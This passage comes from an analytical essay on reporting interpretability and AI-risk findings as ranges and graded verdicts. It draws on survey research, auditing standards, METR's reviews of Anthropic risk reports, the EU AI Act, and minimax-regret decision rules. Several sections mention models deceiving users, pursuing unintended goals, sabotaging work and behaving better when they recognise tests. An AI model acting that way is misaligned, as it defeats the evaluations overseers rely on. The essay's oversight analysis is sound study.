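A more testable worry is that admitting uncertainty makes people trust the source less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on topics such as unemployment, migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty but trusted the number and its source only slightly less, mostly when the statement was in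 words, such as "it could be somewhat higher or lower". Numerical ranges had little effect on trust. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with COVID-19 statistics in several countries and found a similar pattern.

These results support writing "1.2% to 13.9%" rather than "there is some uncertainty around this estimate". They don't show how people would react to a range whose upper end is more than ten times its lower end. And the participants were members of the public, not the regulators or engineers who have to act on the number.

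People can misread a range even when they trust it. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, found that readers vary widely in which values within a range they consider most likely. More numerate readers tended to imagine a bell curve, and adding a best estimate encouraged this. A bell curve is roughly right for many sampling intervals but wrong for an identified set, because the evidence doesn't make the middle more likely than the ends. An auditor should therefore say this next to the range and avoid printing the midpoint.

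Sets of rival explanations may be harder to communicate than ranges. In a 2020 review of research on scientific uncertainty, Gustafson and Rice found that disagreement among experts tended to have negative effects on audiences, while technical uncertainty, such as an error range, usually had neutral or positive ones. Readers could take "We found six circuits that fit equally well" as either kind of uncertainty, so presenting all six as one auditor's result is probably safer than attributing each to a different team.

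### Graded verdicts

Other fields report uncertain findings with a small set of standard verdicts. Under international auditing standards, a financial auditor who is satisfied with a company's accounts gives an unmodified opinion. Otherwise, the verdict depends on what went wrong and how far it reaches:

| Problem | Material but limited | Material and widespread |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain errors | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
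| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An adverse opinion means the accounts are wrong, and a disclaimer means the auditor can't tell. Interpretability reports could use bounds to make the same distinction. In the example, the claim "below 1%" would get an adverse opinion, because even the lower bound is above 1%. The claim "below 5%" would get a disclaimer under assumptions 1 and 2, because the range includes values above and below 5%, but it would pass with assumption 3.

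The verdict alone loses information, though. A range of 4.9% to 5.1% would also lead to a disclaimer, and few people would treat that the same way as 1.2% to 13.9%.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses two scales. One attaches words to probabilities: "likely" means 66% to 100%, "very likely" 90% to 100%, and "very unlikely" 0% to 10%. The other rates confidence from "very low" to "very high", based on the strength of the evidence and how well it agrees. Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that readers took "very likely" to mean well below 90%. In a 2014 study in 24 countries, they found that readers' interpretations were closer to the IPCC's definitions when the numbers appeared next to the words.

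AI developers also use graded words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment as "very unlikely". (Misalignment here means that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend.) The report gives four arguments for this claim, and says that two of them make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two make it "somewhat unlikely".

Whether four weaker arguments add up to a stronger one depends on how they could fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two of the arguments each have a 20% chance of being mistaken and the other two a 35% chance, and that the conclusion is wrong only if all four are mistaken. If their failures are independent, the probability of that is $0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.35 \times 0.35$, or about 0.5%. Without an assumption about how the failures are related, it could be anywhere from 0% to 20%, and it could reach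 20% if one hidden problem would defeat all four. Models recognising tests and behaving better in them could be such a problem, and Anthropic lists as a limitation the possibility that this is more common than it believes. A report that combines several arguments should therefore list what could make them fail together.

### An external review of a real risk report

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page August report, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October.

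In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

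The doubt about detection poses the same problem as a probe with unknown recall. A financial auditor in that position would probably disclaim an opinion. METR's format is more informative, because someone who has to act can use the best guess while knowing how little supports it. The drawback is that the best guess is easier to repeat than the caveat. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits METR, in its heading for this topic, with affirming that the risk is low, which is stronger than a best guess.

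The template would list "The models aren't capable enough" as a numbered assumption, with the upper limit on risk that follows from it, and then present the evidence about the models' goals separately. That evidence would narrow the range only slightly. The breakdown value would be the level of capability at which the assumption no longer limits the risk. If the report omits this value, readers may apply the verdict to the next, more capable model.

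METR (2026) agreed with an earlier Anthropic report that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it called several of the report's supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) judged that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of models automating AI research.

These reviews also show why the evidence entry should cover access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

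METR saw far more evidence for its November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, but could publish less of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. The reviewers included a table of the important evidence they could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see which conclusions they have to take on trust. Much of the important evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it.

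METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) comes close to stating an identified set. The reviewers agree that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but consider it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Since they considered either side of the threshold possible, a plain yes or no on whether the models had crossed it would have misrepresented what they knew.

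Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verification and auditing is premature, because companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone else could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. This is a serious objection to filling in the later entries of the template for a claim like "misalignment risk is low", because there may be no credible assumption that gives a useful bound. It is also a reason to insist on the first entry, since an external reviewer can do little with a claim until the company says exactly what quantity it is about.

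### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to report bounds, but it does require providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to keep technical documentation. Under Annex IV, this documentation must include the system's general logic, the main design choices with their rationale and assumptions, and the testing procedures with signed and dated reports. Providers must also document the expected accuracy overall and for the groups of people the system is meant for, foreseeable unintended outcomes, and why their performance metrics are appropriate.

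Annex IV doesn't mention circuits or features, so a provider can describe a system's general logic without any interpretability research. A provider that does include a circuit could use the required entries on assumptions and metrics to explain which ablation and score the result depends on. But Annex IV doesn't clearly require the provider to look for a second circuit.

Article 86 gives people the right to ask for an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure systems. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must explain clearly what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

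A counterfactual explanation doesn't have to identify the mechanism inside the model. Suppose a system rejects a job applicant with four years of experience. The employer can enter five years instead, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the system still rejects the application. This gives a definite answer about whether the extra year would have changed the decision for this applicant. A different degree or a shorter gap in employment might also have changed it, so an employer who reports only one such change should say that there may be others.

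The main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the original Act scheduled to apply from August 2026. But it covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, so it is unclear how much anyone can use it before December 2027.

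## Making decisions when the answer is a range

A range leaves a decision open when the best choice changes somewhere inside it. In *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) describe many decisions that depend on whether a probability exceeds a threshold, such as whether to treat a patient, release a defendant before trial or act on suspected fraud. For example, an American guideline recommends considering a preventive drug when the predicted risk of invasive breast cancer over the next five years is above 1.66%. The guideline gives no clear advice to a woman whose risk could be anywhere from 1% to 3%.

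Suppose a developer is deciding whether to restrict a model, for instance by requiring human approval for its actions. An audit with an imperfect probe found that the prevalence $\pi$ of deceptive conversations is between 2.1% and 8.5%. On an invented scale, restricting the model causes a loss of 1, mostly from reduced usefulness, and leaving it unrestricted causes a loss of $18\pi$. The two losses are equal when $\pi$ is 1/18, or about 5.6%. The developer should leave the model unrestricted if the prevalence is 4% and restrict it if the prevalence is 7%, but both values are within the audit's range.

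### Three rules

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) gives three rules for choosing when no option is best across the whole range. Let $c(a,\pi)$ be the loss from option $a$ at prevalence $\pi$.

- Minimax cost: choose the option whose largest possible cost is smallest, which means minimising $\max_\pi c(a,\pi)$. (The equivalent rule for benefits is called maximin.)
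- Minimax regret: the regret of an option is its cost minus the cost of the best option at the same prevalence. Choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which means minimising $\max_\pi\,[c(a,\pi) - \min_{a'} c(a',\pi)]$.
- Averaging with a prior: give each prevalence a probability, and choose the option with the lowest average cost. A uniform prior treats every prevalence in the range as equally likely.

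| Option | Cost at 2.1% | Cost at 8.5% | Largest cost | Largest regret | Average cost, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 1 |
| Don't restrict | 0.38 | 1.53 | 1.53 | 0.53 | 0.95 |

Under minimax loss, the developer restricts the model, because the worst-case loss is 1 with restriction and 1.53 without it. Under minimax regret, the developer leaves the model unrestricted, because the maximum regret is 0.53 for that choice and 0.62 for restricting. A uniform prior also leads the developer to leave the model unrestricted, but only narrowly. If the loss from leaving the model unrestricted were 19 times the prevalence instead of 18, all three rules would lead to restriction.

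### Why the rules disagree

Here, minimax cost depends only on the upper end of the range. If the range were 0.1% to 5.6%, the developer would still restrict the model, accepting up to 0.98 in extra cost to avoid a possible extra cost of less than 0.01.

A developer who follows this rule would also pay nothing to learn the exact prevalence, because the answer might be 8.5%, and the developer would then have paid for the test and still have to restrict the model. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) proves more generally that, in a large class of problems, ignoring the data is optimal under maximin if the decision-maker has to commit to a plan before seeing them.

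Minimax regret takes both ends into account. If the range runs from $L$ to $U$, with the threshold inside it, the largest regret is $18U - 1$ without a restriction and $1 - 18L$ with one. The developer therefore restricts the model when

$$18U - 1 > 1 - 18L, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{L+U}{2} > \frac{1}{18}.$$

Minimax regret compares the midpoint of the range, 5.3%, with the threshold of 5.6%. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) gives the same rule for a doctor choosing between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively. The average under a uniform prior is also the midpoint, so the two approaches always agree in this kind of problem. But minimax regret doesn't assume that the middle of the range is likelier than the ends. It uses the midpoint only because comparing it with the threshold shows which of the two possible mistakes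 could be worse.

The two approaches differ on how much a better test is worth. Under minimax regret, learning the exact prevalence is worth up to 0.53 to the developer, the largest regret it would otherwise risk. With a uniform prior, it is worth only about 0.12, because the test would probably not change the decision, and when it did, the improvement would often be small.

Minimax regret also has the awkward property that adding an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the developer could also retrain the model, which works better when there are more examples of deception to learn from. Retraining costs 1.2 at a prevalence of 2.1%, and its cost falls steadily to 0.8 at 8.5%. Leaving the model alone now has a largest regret of 0.73, because retraining would have been the best choice at 8.5%. Restricting still has a largest regret of 0.62, and retraining has 0.82. So the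 developer now restricts the model, although the costs of restricting it and of leaving it alone haven't changed.

If the developer can restrict the model for only some users, Manski's formula for dividing people between two treatments recommends restricting it for a share of

$$\frac{0.53}{0.53+0.62} \approx 46\%.$$

The largest regret is then about 0.29, half what it would be under either all-or-nothing choice. This works only if losses grow in proportion to the number of users. If deceiving a single user could cause most of the harm, restricting the model for half of them might achieve little. Where splitting users isn't possible, minimax regret can require a random choice instead, which a developer might struggle to defend to a regulator. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that when the identification problem is severe enough, every rule optimal by this standard sometimes randomises.

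### When the range itself may be wrong

The ends of the range, treated as exact so far, are estimates in practice, and ignoring this can lead to the wrong choice. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2022), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, recommend calculating each option's largest regret for every plausible position of the range and then averaging. This method uses the worst case only for uncertainty that more data would not remove, and averages over the rest.

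For example, suppose the lower end is known to be 5%, and the upper end is equally likely to be 5% or 7%. If the developer uses the average upper end of 6%, the largest regret is 0.08 without a restriction and 0.10 with one, so it does not restrict the model. But the largest regret without a restriction is 0 if the upper end is 5% and 0.26 if it is 7%. The average is 0.13, which is more than 0.10, so the developer should restrict the model. Christensen and colleagues applied their method to 14 trials of job-training programmes, to decide whether to offer such a programme to young people in Germany. For some groups, their method gave a different recommendation from using the estimates directly.

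The assumptions behind the range could also be wrong. Dominitz and Manski (2026) suggest giving each possibility a weight between 0 and 1, called its degree of membership, and multiplying regrets by these weights. Unlike probabilities, the weights needn't add up to 1. Suppose the developer doubts that prevalence could be below 3% and gives those values a weight of one half. The largest weighted regret from restricting falls from 0.62 to 0.46, which is less than 0.53, so the developer restricts the model.

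Dominitz and Manski also allow a weight for possibilities that nobody has listed. If the developer gives these a weight of 0.2, and thinks the loss from leaving the model unrestricted could then be up to 5 greater than the loss from restricting it, the weighted regret is 1, and again the developer restricts. This puts the precautionary principle into numbers and makes the reasons for caution explicit, but an analyst could justify almost any precaution by choosing large enough numbers. Dominitz and Manski concede that people may find it hard to assign a weight to the unlisted possibilities.

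### What a prior can and can't add

The Bayesian approach is to average over the range using a prior. Its main attraction is that it uses everything the decision-maker believes, including experience with similar probes. People who start with different priors usually come to agree as data accumulate, but they may never do so when a quantity is only partially identified.

Write $q$ for the share of conversations that the probe flags and $e$ for its two error rates. The data provide information about $q$ only, so the updated beliefs are

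$$p(q, e \mid \text{data}) = p(q \mid \text{data})\; p(e \mid q).$$

*On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) gives this formula in general form. With enough conversations, the first factor settles on a flag rate of 3%. The second factor is the auditor's prior belief about the error rates of a probe that flags 3% of conversations. Poirier (1998) writes in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* that there is "no Bayesian free lunch". Learning $q$ can change the auditor's overall view of recall, but only in the way the prior already specified.

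Three auditors could therefore see the same millions of conversations and still disagree:

| Belief, given a flag rate of 3% | Average prevalence | Average cost of not restricting |
|---|---|---|
| Every prevalence from 2.1% to 8.5% is equally likely | 5.3% | 0.95 |
| Every recall from 30% to 95% is equally likely, and so is every false positive rate from 0.5% to 1% | 4.0% | 0.73 |
| As in the second row, but recall is at most 50% | 5.9% | 1.05 |

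The first two auditors both tried to be neutral, one about prevalence and the other about the probe's error rates, but got noticeably different averages. The third would restrict the model. The flag rate can't show which of them is right, but a better measurement of recall could.

A Bayesian interval can also make the data seem more informative than they are. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) shows that in large samples the usual Bayesian interval leaves out part of the estimated identified set. With the uniform prior on prevalence, the central 95% interval is about 2.3% to 8.3% however many conversations the auditor collects, even though the data don't rule out 2.2% or 8.4%.

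*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes a compromise, proposed by Giacomini and Kitagawa, that keeps a single prior for what the data can settle and allows every possible prior for the rest. In the example, the average prevalence could then be anything from 2.1% to 8.5%, so the developer must again choose between minimax rules. The method is still useful for checking an ordinary Bayesian analysis. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) applies it to a model of the oil market and finds that the prior had little influence on the estimated effects of a supply shock. The paper also notes that in some other economic applications, much of the apparent information came from the prior.

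A prior is most helpful when evidence supports it, such as the measured recall of similar probes on confirmed cases of deception. Without such evidence, the auditor should report the decision under several priors, so that the developer can see whether the choice of prior changes the decision.

### Whether wide bounds are any use

Critics have long complained that bounds are too wide to help anyone. Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran helped develop a worst-case analysis of surveys with missing answers in 1954, but by 1977 considered the resulting values too large to be useful.

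The usefulness of a range depends on both its width and where the threshold is. The range of 2.1% to 8.5% is wide, with an upper end about four times the lower. But suppose restricting the model causes a loss of 1, and leaving it unrestricted causes a loss of 10 times the prevalence. The threshold is then 10%, and no value in the range justifies a restriction. If the multiple is 50 instead of 10, the threshold falls to 2%, and a restriction is justified across the whole range. The range leaves the decision open only for multiples between about 12 and 48.

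Some ranges are useless for a given decision, for instance when an auditor knows nothing about a probe's recall. Assuming an arbitrary recall to get a single number would make the decision easier but no better informed, and it would remove the main reason to measure recall.

### Whether developers could hide behind the width

A developer could argue that nobody has proved its model harmful, and avoid any measurement that might prove it. Whether this works depends on who has the burden of proof.

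If a regulator can restrict a model only when the lower bound is above the threshold, uncertainty benefits the developer. In the example, the lower bound is 2.1% and the threshold is 5.6%, so the model stays unrestricted and the developer has little reason to improve the probe. If the developer instead has to show that the upper bound is below the threshold, uncertainty disadvantages the developer. The developer would have to establish that the probe's recall is above 45.5%, which gives it a reason to look for confirmed examples of deception.

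Minimax regret falls between these two rules, and a developer could exploit it by choosing which limits on the error rates to claim. With a threshold of 5%, a developer that can support a minimum recall of only 18.9% instead of 30% has to restrict the model, because the upper bound rises to 13.6% and the midpoint to 7.9%. If it instead claims that the false positive rate might be as high as 2%, the lower bound falls to 1.1% and the midpoint to 4.8%, and that claim alone would let it avoid a restriction. Someone other than the developer should therefore set the limits on the error rates, or at least check them.

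Statistical tests can also shift the burden of proof unintentionally. Manski criticises the convention in medical trials of allowing a 5% chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment but a 10% to 20% chance of wrongly rejecting one. Suppose a regulator applied the 5% and 20% limits with an unrestricted model as the status quo. At a prevalence of 2.1%, a 5% chance of wrongly restricting the model gives an expected regret of $0.05 \times 0.62$, or 0.03. At 8.5%, a 20% chance of wrongly leaving it unrestricted gives $0.20 \times 0.53$, or 0.11. The regulator would accept more than three times as much expected loss from the second mistake, although nothing about deception justifies this difference.

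Requiring a low upper bound seems right for severe or irreversible harms. For minor harms, it would keep useful models restricted because of remote possibilities, a weakness it shares with minimax cost. The cost estimates also need scrutiny, since a developer that can't change the range may still argue that a restriction would cost more than the regulator thinks.

### Whether practical success is enough

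Some interpretability researchers would say that the search for a unique explanation is a distraction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for a practical problem, and recommends trying simple methods such as prompting and probing first. On this view, if a method reliably finds or prevents bad behaviour, it hardly matters whether another explanation fits equally well.

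Many decisions don't depend on which circuit is the mechanism, and bounds can show which ones. In the two-pathway network, the circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A,B\}$ fit the ordinary behaviour equally well but give different effects for setting $A$ alone to zero. Under all three, setting both nodes to zero changes the output on exactly a share $p$ of inputs. Someone who wants to turn the behaviour off can therefore set both to zero without knowing which circuit is the mechanism.

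Removing a whole plane from a layer leaves the same activations whichever pair of directions analysts use to describe that plane. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, prove a similar result for a central bank that announces a future path for interest rates. The best announcement depends on the space spanned by several kinds of policy shock, so economists needn't identify each shock separately.

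The mechanism matters again when someone wants to try something untested. A developer who trusts circuit $\{A\}$ might disable only $A$ and find that the behaviour continues through $B$. Success on a proxy task may also not carry over to the real problem. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* acknowledges the appeal of the pragmatic approach but criticises judging success by a chosen downstream metric.

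Manski similarly criticizes economists who replace the question they care about with one they can answer precisely. In the lottery for places on a training course, if nobody does the opposite of their assignment, the data show an effect of exactly 30 percentage points for the 80% of people whose attendance depends on the lottery. A government that wants to train everyone also needs to know the effect on the other 20%. The lottery alone puts the effect for the whole group between 17 and 37 points. That range is enough to justify the course if it is worth running for a gain of 10 points, but if it takes a gain of 25, the government needs more evidence or another assumption, even though it has a precise answer for most people.
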